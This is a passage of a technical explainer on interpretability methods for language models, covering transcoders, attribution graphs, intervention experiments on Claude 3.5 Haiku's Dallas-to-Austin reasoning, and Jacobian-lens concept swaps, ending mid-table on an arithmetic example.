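Researchers can look for links between features by ablating a feature in one layer and measuring how features in later layers change, as Mueller did in Pythia-70M. But the result holds only for the prompt tested, because the MLP between two features is nonlinear and the effect of one on the other depends on what else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a feature after an MLP layer that depends on a feature for Polish last names before it. Patching on one input can reveal this dependence, but it can't show whether the later feature would also respond to English last names.

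A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the MLP layer itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and estimates the MLP's output $y$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{y} = b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

The transcoder's formulas resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $e_i$ is its encoder direction, which determines what the feature responds to. But a transcoder has to produce the MLP's output for $x$ rather than reproduce $x$ itself, so its features replace the MLP's neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream, applies its own threshold and writes the result back. No other nonlinear MLP step comes between one feature's output and the next feature's input.

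If a Dallas feature has the decoder direction (1, 2) and a Texas feature in a later layer has the encoder direction (0.4, 0.4), the weight between them at the same token is $1\times 0.4 + 2\times 0.4 = 1.2$. Each unit of Dallas activation adds 1.2 to the Texas feature's input. The weight depends only on these two directions, so researchers can compute it without running a prompt. Many such weights have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together.

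Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, tend to repeat themselves. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each passing the signal to the next. They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimate for layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all the features so far:

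$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The vector $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the directions they write to layer $\ell$. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activation. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 of them active at a typical token.

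The cross-layer version collapsed the seven Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the model really works that way, the shorter path describes it less faithfully.

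Researchers are still changing these dictionaries. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, uses a different method to allocate the limited number of active features across layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from MLP neurons, so the approach doesn't require transcoders.

### A replacement model for a single prompt

Ameisen and colleagues built what they called a replacement model by replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate and leaving the attention layers unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, so errors can build up across layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that an exact copy of each MLP's computation would give similar results whether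 its encoders received the original residual stream or one containing such errors.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model, with three adjustments taken from the original model's run:

- **Error terms.** At each token and layer, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.
- **Attention patterns.** They fix how much each token attends to every other token.
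- **Normalisation.** They fix the numbers by which the model divides its vectors when rescaling them.

The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. It is built to do this, so the agreement isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. To compare their mechanisms, researchers have to make the same change in both models and check whether the effects match.

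Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the remaining connections linear, so the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. An attention head normally computes where to attend and moves information from there. Moving the information is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. If a head attends to Bryant's name with a weight of 0.5 and the activity there doubles, the amount it moves also doubles.

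### Edges, influence and pruning

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. It has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, for each active feature at each token, for the error terms, and for the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the linear weight between them. This resembles the attribution formula for a sparse autoencoder feature, in which activation is multiplied by sensitivity. The target can now be another feature, and the sensitivity is exact within the local replacement model, at least up to the target's threshold.

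The weight $w_{s\to t}$ includes every linear route from the source to the target, whether it stays in the residual stream or passes through one or more attention heads. If a head attends to the Dallas token with a weight of 0.5 and copies its contents unchanged, a decoder-encoder pair that would give a weight of 1.2 at the same token gives 0.6 along this route. For a cross-layer feature, the calculation also sums the feature's outputs to each layer before the target reads.

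The edges coming into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from a fixed bias, so researchers can see what made the feature active. An error node has no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. For a malware request written in garbled letters, nearly all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

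A feature can also affect the output through other features. To measure this, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along all paths is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers single edges, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares of its edges. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because the model computes in one direction and the graph has no loops.

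A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They chose the thresholds by hand to balance completeness and readability. On one prompt about an acronym, the usual threshold kept 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% kept 236.

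### A three-node example

Suppose a graph contains a Dallas feature, a Texas feature and the output "Austin", with these invented values:

- The Dallas feature has an activation of 2.
- The weight from Dallas to Texas is 1.2, so that edge is $2\times 1.2 = 2.4$. Texas gets another 0.6 from nodes outside the example, for an activation of 3.
- The weight from Texas to Austin is 1, so that edge is 3.
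- The weight from Dallas directly to Austin is 0.5, so that edge is 1.

Austin's logit is therefore $3 + 1 = 4$. Texas supplies 75% of it and Dallas supplies 25% directly. Dallas also supplies 80% of the input to Texas. Its total influence on Austin is

$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.80\times 0.75}_{\text{through Texas}} = 0.85$$

If we remove the Dallas feature from this small network, the Texas feature falls from 3 to 0.6 and Austin's logit falls by 3.4 (85%), from 4 to 0.6. If we remove Dallas but hold Texas at 3, the logit falls by only 1. The difference of 2.4 is the part of the effect that runs through Texas.

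Influence and the effect of removal match here because every edge is positive and Texas stays above its threshold. If Texas needed an input of at least 1 to be active, removing Dallas would switch Texas off and Austin's logit would fall to 0. Negative edges cause a larger mismatch. If the direct edge from Dallas to Austin were −2.4 instead of 1, the direct and indirect effects of Dallas would cancel, and removing it would leave the logit unchanged. Its influence would still be large because the calculation ignores signs. A high influence score means a node is involved in producing the output, but researchers have to look at the signs of its edges to see whether it raises or lowers the output's logit.

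### The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. The graph contained many features with similar roles, so they sorted these by hand into groups, which they call supernodes:

| Group | What its features represent or do |
|---|---|
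| Dallas | The city named in the prompt |
| state | The word or idea "state" |
| capital | The word "capital", or the idea of a capital in several languages |
| Texas | Various subjects connected with the state, not tied to one city |
| say a capital | Make the model more likely to name a capital city |
| say Austin | Make the model more likely to output "Austin" |

The "capital" group represents what the question asks for, while the "say a capital" group makes the model more likely to name a capital. Lindsey and colleagues label output groups by what their features promote as well as by the text that activates them. For example, one feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but they put it there because "Austin" is the token it promotes most.

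The main path runs from the Dallas features to the Texas features, with some input from the "state" features. On a second path, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the score for Austin, both directly and by activating the "say Austin" features. The question's two requirements, the right state and a capital city, therefore follow largely separate paths through the graph until near the end.

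The graph also has an edge from the Dallas features straight to the "say Austin" features, which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. The model could have learned to associate the two cities because they often appear together in text about Texas. But a direct edge in a cross-layer graph doesn't always correspond to a direct step in the model. One cross-layer feature can write to many later layers, so the edge could represent an effect that the original model produces through an intermediate Texas step, much as the Copenhagen graph left out the exchange with Denmark. The later evidence on shortcuts therefore matters more than this one edge.

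### Inhibiting one group at a time

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They chose the groups and labels before measuring any effects. They set the features in one group to −2 times their original activations and recorded the activations of the other groups and the model's output. The table gives the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with each group's activation as a percentage of its original value.

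| Inhibited group | What fell most | Remaining groups | Leading completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin", to 0% | 88–100% | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| state | No group fell below 41% | 41–96% | Austin 91% |
| Texas | "say Austin", to 21% | 100–101% | Nothing above 11%; Austin 6% |
| capital | "say a capital" and "say Austin", to 5% or less | 67–93% | "Texas" 66% |
| say a capital | "say Austin", to 18% | 91–100% | "Texas" 76%, Austin 1% |

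Inhibiting the Dallas features led Haiku to name the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features usually led it to answer "Texas", the correct state, instead of a capital. These errors fit the graph, in which the path through Texas carries information about which state to use and the other path promotes naming its capital. General disruption of the model wouldn't readily explain why each intervention changed only one part of the answer.

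Inhibiting the "state" features weakened several other groups of features but had little effect on the answer, which is consistent with the smaller role of the "state" features in the graph. The word "state" may add little here because Dallas already points strongly to Texas.

When the Texas features were inhibited, Haiku's predictions were spread over words such as "located" and "not". We might have expected it to name a different capital, as it did when the Dallas features were inhibited, because the "say a capital" features remained at full strength. The strength of the intervention may explain the difference. Inhibiting Dallas reduced the Texas features to zero, whereas inhibiting Texas directly pushed them to −2 times their original values, which they could never reach on a normal run. Later layers may not handle such values well.

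### Which conditions the experiments meet

The Texas features were present on a prompt that didn't name the state. They depended on the Dallas features, because they disappeared when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited those features. The Bryant experiment lacked evidence for this link. The output depended on the Texas features, since inhibiting them reduced the probability of Austin from 98% to 6%.

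These experiments don't measure mediation, which here means how much of Dallas's effect on Austin passes through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited Dallas alone, which cut off both the path through Texas and any shortcut. In the three-node example, we could remove Dallas while holding Texas at its old value, which separated the direct effect of 1 from the indirect effect of 2.4. The corresponding test in Haiku would inhibit the Dallas features, keep the Texas features at 100%, and record how much of Austin's probability remained. Swapping Texas for California made Haiku answer "Sacramento", which is further evidence that later steps use the identity of the state.

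As in the Bryant experiment, the results don't show whether later layers look up the state's capital or whether the Texas features directly raise the score for Austin. The graph is consistent with both, because the Texas features affect the output directly as well as through "say Austin".

### Why some of the checks could hardly fail

The drop in the Texas features when Dallas is inhibited is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method partly guarantees it. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure called constrained patching:

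1. Run the model normally and compute the features.
2. Change the chosen features, and work out how this changes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer.
3. Fix the MLP outputs in those layers at the new values.
4. Let the original model compute the remaining layers.

Researchers hold the layers' outputs fixed during the intervention to avoid counting an effect twice. Suppose a Dallas feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 2's activity also helps cause layer 3's activity in the original model. If researchers added the change at layer 2, let layer 3 respond, and then added the change at layer 3, that layer would contain both its response and the added change.

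But within the fixed layers, the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. In the three-node example, changing the Dallas feature from 2 to −4 changes the input to the Texas feature by $-6\times 1.2 = -7.2$, from 3 to −4.2, so the Texas feature switches off. The weight of 1.2 comes from the two features' directions, and the graph's edge was computed with the same weight. The graph's prediction about this direct effect can fail only if the Texas feature reads from a layer after the fixed range, because the model's own MLPs may then add something that the graph missed.

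The informative tests therefore measure effects further downstream. Suppose a graph contains a path from feature A to B, then to C, and then to a token. Inhibiting A will reduce B almost automatically, but C and the token may not respond as predicted, because the path from B to C might exist only in the replacement model. In tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the original model and the local replacement responded fairly similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the differences grew over later layers.

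Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important check. Haiku's own later layers produce the output, and its meaning doesn't depend on how researchers have labeled the features. The changes from Austin to Albany and Sacramento, or from Austin to "Texas", are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the matching changes inside the graph. But they are weaker evidence about the order of the steps, because a group of features can affect the output without acting through the features that come next in the diagram.

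The choice of settings also makes a positive result easier to get. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also often had to use negative multiples because setting features to zero didn't change the output much, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism. So an effect at −2 doesn't show that the answer would have changed if the features had been absent. However, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) found in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that setting the intermediate group to zero was enough to lower the probability of the correct answer on two-hop questions in Gemma-2-2B.

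### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns shows which information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. For many prompts, the reason is what most needs explaining. One prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The main path in the graph leads from the first "Sally" to the answer, but the graph doesn't show how the model found that name by matching the second "Aunt" with the first. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

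Features that mainly affect attention can also look unimportant. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it mattered mostly by affecting where the model attended. They kept attention fixed during their interventions too, so those experiments couldn't reveal such an effect. If the Dallas experiments also kept attention fixed, they could have underestimated the effect of the "state" features, which might help direct attention to Dallas.

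The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar people or things can suppress these "decline" features. An answer may depend on that suppression, but the suppressed features have no nodes in an ordinary graph. Researchers can find some of them by comparing the prompt with one about an unfamiliar name.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

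In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head's score for attending from token $q$ to token $k$ depends on the residual stream vectors at both. For a basic attention layer, the score is $x_q^{\top} W x_k$, where $W$ is a matrix specific to the head. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

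$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\,\big(d_i^{\top} W d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each pair has one feature at the token that may receive information and one at the token that may supply it. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the last factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 300 active features at each token, there are 90,000 pairs, so researchers rank them by the size of their contributions and inspect the largest.

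Researchers also need to know which heads are responsible for an edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because two features may be several layers apart. If each layer had ten heads, a signal could pass through any one of them or stay in the residual stream, giving 11 choices per layer. Over five layers that makes $11^5 = 161{,}051$ routes, not counting the different tokens it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. A signal then passes through at most one head per edge, so they can calculate how much each head contributes. However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges may describe less of the model's behaviour on other prompts.

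For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the calculation of where these heads attend. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature at option B and adding it at another option changed the model's answer.

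Attention can also do work that a person would expect to require a separate intermediate step. When Haiku was asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads responded when the stated colour and "banana" matched, and others responded when they didn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They didn't find clear evidence that Haiku first worked out "yellow" and then compared it with the colour in the question.

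The published examples don't include the Dallas prompt, so they don't explain what causes Haiku to move information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. The method also explains attention scores better than the final attention pattern. A head divides its attention among tokens, so it may attend to Dallas because that token's score is high or because something lowered the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues could see such negative contributions, but had to look for the important ones by hand. Training a model to use fewer attention connections can make this search easier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2, and about a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens were then needed to explain 90% of the attribution.

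## Swapping the intermediate to see whether the answer follows

If Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" by looking up the capital of the state it has represented, replacing its representation of Texas with one of California should make it answer "Sacramento". In a swap, researchers suppress one intermediate, insert another, and check whether the answer changes to match. This is a stricter test than removal because almost any damage to the model could make "Austin" less likely, while a swap succeeds only if the model gives one specific new answer.

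### Replacing Texas with California

To find features to insert, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The attribution graph for the Oakland prompt had the same layout as the first, with California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

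Haiku had also leaned towards Sacramento when they merely inhibited the Dallas features. But no answer stood out when they inhibited the Texas features without inserting anything, so the inserted features probably did produce the new answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for other places. Features for places that weren't US states needed a stronger injection before the answer changed. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the Dallas prompt. The word "state" in the prompt may also have made them less effective.

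The inserted features came from real runs, but the researchers chose how strongly to activate them, so the results don't show that Haiku would normally represent a place that strongly. The examples were also few and hand-picked, so they can't show how often a swap works.

### A direction for every word

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran swaps on a larger scale with a different kind of direction. Their Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the model's vocabulary, including "spider" and "ant", so researchers don't have to train a dictionary or name its features.

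A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final residual stream vector would change if one coordinate at layer $\ell$ rose slightly. The lens averages these matrices:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}\right), \qquad u \ge s$$

Here $h_{\ell,s}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $s$, and $z_u$ is the final vector at position $u$. The average covers every position $s$, every position $u \ge s$, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. On a single prompt, the slopes mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging keeps mostly the general tendency. Attribution differs mainly in that it uses the gradient on one prompt to explain the output on that prompt.

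The product $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, has one row per token. The row for "spider" is its Jacobian-lens vector, $v_{\text{spider}}$. Ignoring the final rescaling, the dot product of this vector with the activity $h_\ell$ estimates how much that activity pushes the model toward outputting "spider" now or later. Ranking all tokens by their dot products gives a readout, a list of words for one layer and one position.

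An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and treats activity in the middle of the model as if it were in the final layer's format. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" topped the Jacobian lens's list in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

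In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, unspoken concepts appeared in the readouts between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they only predicted the next token.

### The J-space and its share of the activity

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any activity vector equals many different sums of Jacobian-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of sums that use at most $k$ of these vectors, with non-negative coefficients, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. Despite its name, J-space isn't an ordinary subspace, because adding two of these sums can give one that needs 50 vectors.

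The limit is 25 because, at a typical position in the middle layers, adding more than about that many vectors improved the reconstruction no more than adding random directions did. With 25 vectors, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activity beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of the information.

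### Exchanging two coordinates

To swap a source concept for a target concept, Gurnee and colleagues put their two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and work out how much of each the activity $h$ contains. They then exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the two coordinates $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The component of $h$ orthogonal to both vectors stays the same.

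Suppose $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_{\text{ant}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activity is $h = (3.3, 0.4, 2)$. Then $h$ contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant", and a third coordinate that involves neither. Swapping the two amounts gives 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", so the activity becomes $(2.3, 2.4, 2)$. A plain dot product of the original $h$ with $v_{\text{ant}}$ would have measured 2.3 units of "ant" instead of 0.5, because the two directions overlap and most of that total comes from "spider". The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap.

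At the standard strength, the researchers don't have to choose how much "ant" to insert, because "ant" is set to the amount of "spider" that the model had produced. They can also double the change, which in the example would leave −2 units of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant". These values may be well outside the normal range.

### Swapping unspoken steps

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" appeared in the readout at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer became "6".

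Other swaps changed a planned rhyme and an answer in Chinese. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model had "fight" in its readout before it began the next line, which ended "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" produced "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its readout included the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

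A systematic test used 50 two-hop questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap counted as a success only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used logit-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

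The researchers also tested whether the model could use one concept to answer several questions. They swapped the concept "France" for "China" inside the model on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at standard strength and 101 at double strength. These prompts named the concept outright, so the test concerned how later steps use a concept, not whether the model had inferred it.

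The success rate varied greatly by category. At standard strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail where the model's activity barely matched the source concept's vector before the swap. Exchanging a coordinate close to zero changes little, so such a failure doesn't show that the model answered without the concept. The model may represent small numbers along directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

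### Whether the rest of the activity matters

Activity outside the J-space could also carry the intermediate. To measure its contribution, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For example, they averaged the activity over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split this vector into a J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. The table shows how often a swap produced the matching answer on 90 two-hop prompts.

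| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two token vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Swapping the remainder changed some answers, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept the J-space coordinates from changing in response (last row). The remainder therefore affected answers mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

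However, the test inserts a representation directly and leaves the question unchanged, so it doesn't measure how much of the effect of words such as "spins webs" passes through the "spider" representation.

### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active Jacobian-lens vectors at each token over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from near the maximum to almost zero when they used the widest band.

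They repeated this on a wider set of fourteen tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out and extracting an answer from a passage. On analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, a letter-shifting cipher and trivia questions, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of the unspoken ones.

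The model had to produce an answer itself in the tasks that failed, while in several of the tasks that still worked it could choose one from the prompt or a short list. The number of steps alone doesn't explain the difference, since many trivia questions need only one fact.

Another test used passages of Spanish text that never named their language. "Spanish" still appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the stated language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation remained fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language and had little effect on the continuations.

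A similar experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change the line breaks.

A model can therefore hold the same information in more than one form and use different forms for different tasks. If a swap fails, the model may still have used the intermediate in another form.

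### How these vectors differ from autoencoder features

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the Jacobian lens finds its vectors using their average effects on the model's output, so it is less surprising that changing them affects the output. But the lens selects the "spider" vector because that vector makes the model more likely to say "spider", and its effect on the model's answer about the number of legs is a separate finding.

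The lens also takes less work to set up. It beat the logit lens and a trained alternative with as few as 10 passages, and its vectors are already labeled. Its main limitation is that each vector represents a single token. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so the readout contains only the fragment "phot".

To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each whole word by averaging the activity at the end of passages that lead up to it. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector for the "Beethoven" vector changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the names' first fragments did not produce this change.

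Autoencoder features can represent things that have no convenient name. Gurnee and colleagues compared these features with Jacobian-lens vectors, excluding features that mainly trigger the next word. In any layer, at most about 15% of the remaining features lined up with a small set of the vectors. The rest mostly represented syntax and other bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

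The next MLP layer amplified Jacobian-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which fits the earlier finding that weakly active features can have large effects. In the first of the middle layers, the best-aligned autoencoder features were amplified even more, so some of them may be closer than the token vectors to the directions the model uses.

### Reproductions on smaller models

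*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, tested the method on four open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. When the models were asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, "Paris" ranked high in all four Jacobian-lens readouts many layers before it appeared in the logit lens. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed answers to match. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the answer for the continent changed from Europe (probability 0.88) to Asia (0.90).

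As a control, *JLence* applied the same France-to-China swap to a question about Germany. If the swap affected only France, the answer should have stayed Berlin. It stayed Berlin on Qwen2.5-7B, where Beijing reached a probability of only about 0.005. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability of Berlin fell from 0.48 to 0.008. On Gemma-2-9b, Beijing became the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.72.

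Overlap between the directions for European countries could explain these failures. Suppose the vectors for France and Germany have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.7, and both are orthogonal to the vector for China. An activation with 3 units of "Germany" would register as 2.1 units of "France", and the swap would turn those 2.1 units into "China". Getting the expected answer to a question about France therefore doesn't prove that the swap changed only France.

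The selective loss of reasoning didn't reproduce either. When *JLence* removed 40 fixed J-space directions from Gemma-2-9b, multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% when it removed random directions. Swapping Spanish for French changed the continuation of a passage as well as the stated language. *JLence* attributes the difference from the original results to model size, which is plausible. The procedure may also have contributed, since *JLence* removed 40 fixed directions rather than the ten most active ones at each token.

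### When a concept needs more than one vector

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to vision-language models. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and swapped "Canada" for "Australia". The model then output "Australia" when asked for the country, but still output "Ottawa" when asked for the country's capital.

They suspected that one token captures too little of a concept that comes from an image. For each flag, they therefore selected the vectors that together best reconstructed what set its activity apart from that of other flags. For Canada, these included "Canadian" and "maple" as well as "Canada". They then ran the model on both flags and replaced the source activity along all these directions with the target activity:

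$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{source}} + P\,h_{\text{target}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the selected directions, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. With 25 vectors per country, the capital in the answer changed to "Canberra". Across a set of flags, even five vectors per country redirected nearly every capital. Sets of about eight forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half.

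The method also worked for some longer chains. When the question asked for the region containing a country's capital, replacing Canada with Greece changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". But when the question asked for the code of the capital's airport, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the answer from CPH to SIN instead of KIN, the correct code for Kingston. Removing or damaging the original intermediate can produce a wrong answer like this, so a swap should count as a success only when the predicted answer appears.

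Huang and Wang also compared the real flag with a plain grey image, which gave the model no country to identify. When they used 35 vectors to copy the country's activity from the flag run into the grey-image run, the model recovered about 85% of the capitals. When they overwrote that activity in the flag run with activity from the grey-image run, most answers stayed the same. Only 15% of cases passed both tests, meaning that copying restored the capital and overwriting changed the answer. Across nine models from three families, fewer answers depended on the selected directions as model size increased.

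These results are compatible if the country is represented in more than one place. Suppose the selected directions hold 2 units of evidence for Canada and the rest of the activity holds 1. Removing the 2 units still leaves 1 for Canada, so the model answers "Ottawa". Replacing them with 2 units for Australia puts Australia ahead by 2 to 1, so the model answers "Canberra". In the grey-image run, there is no competing evidence for another country, so 2 units for Canada are enough. A swap can therefore succeed even when the original answer didn't depend on the part researchers replaced.

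### Does the swap insert the answer itself?

A swap from "spider" to "ant" could produce "6" without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. "Ant" and "6" often occur together, so the "ant" vector might point partly towards "6". If the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.2, inserting 3 units of "ant" would also add 0.6 units in the direction of "6", and later layers might pass that on. The California features in Haiku could likewise have raised the score for Sacramento directly.

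Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, argues that the France-to-China swap would have changed at most one of the answers if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The swap changed several, which is good evidence for a shared representation, but that representation might still promote the answers directly. Suppose "China" adds 1 to the scores of Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and a question about capitals adds 1 to every capital. Beijing then wins with a score of 2, although no step has looked up the capital of China.

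Gurnee and colleagues tested the objection by comparing the depths at which two swaps work. If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some "6", replacing "8" with "6" directly should work in the same layers. Instead, swapping the intermediate worked earlier in the model, by a median of about 17%. Later layers could use an intermediate swapped in at those depths, but not yet an answer. The comparison covered only successful swaps on Sonnet 4.5. The median also doesn't rule out individual cases in which the vector did carry the answer.

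An arithmetic problem provides a sharper test, because the same inserted value should lead to different answers at different steps. To solve $(4+17)\times 2+7$, a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues inserted 63 in place of each intermediate:

| Swap | Remaining calculation | Answer that should follow |
|---|---|---|
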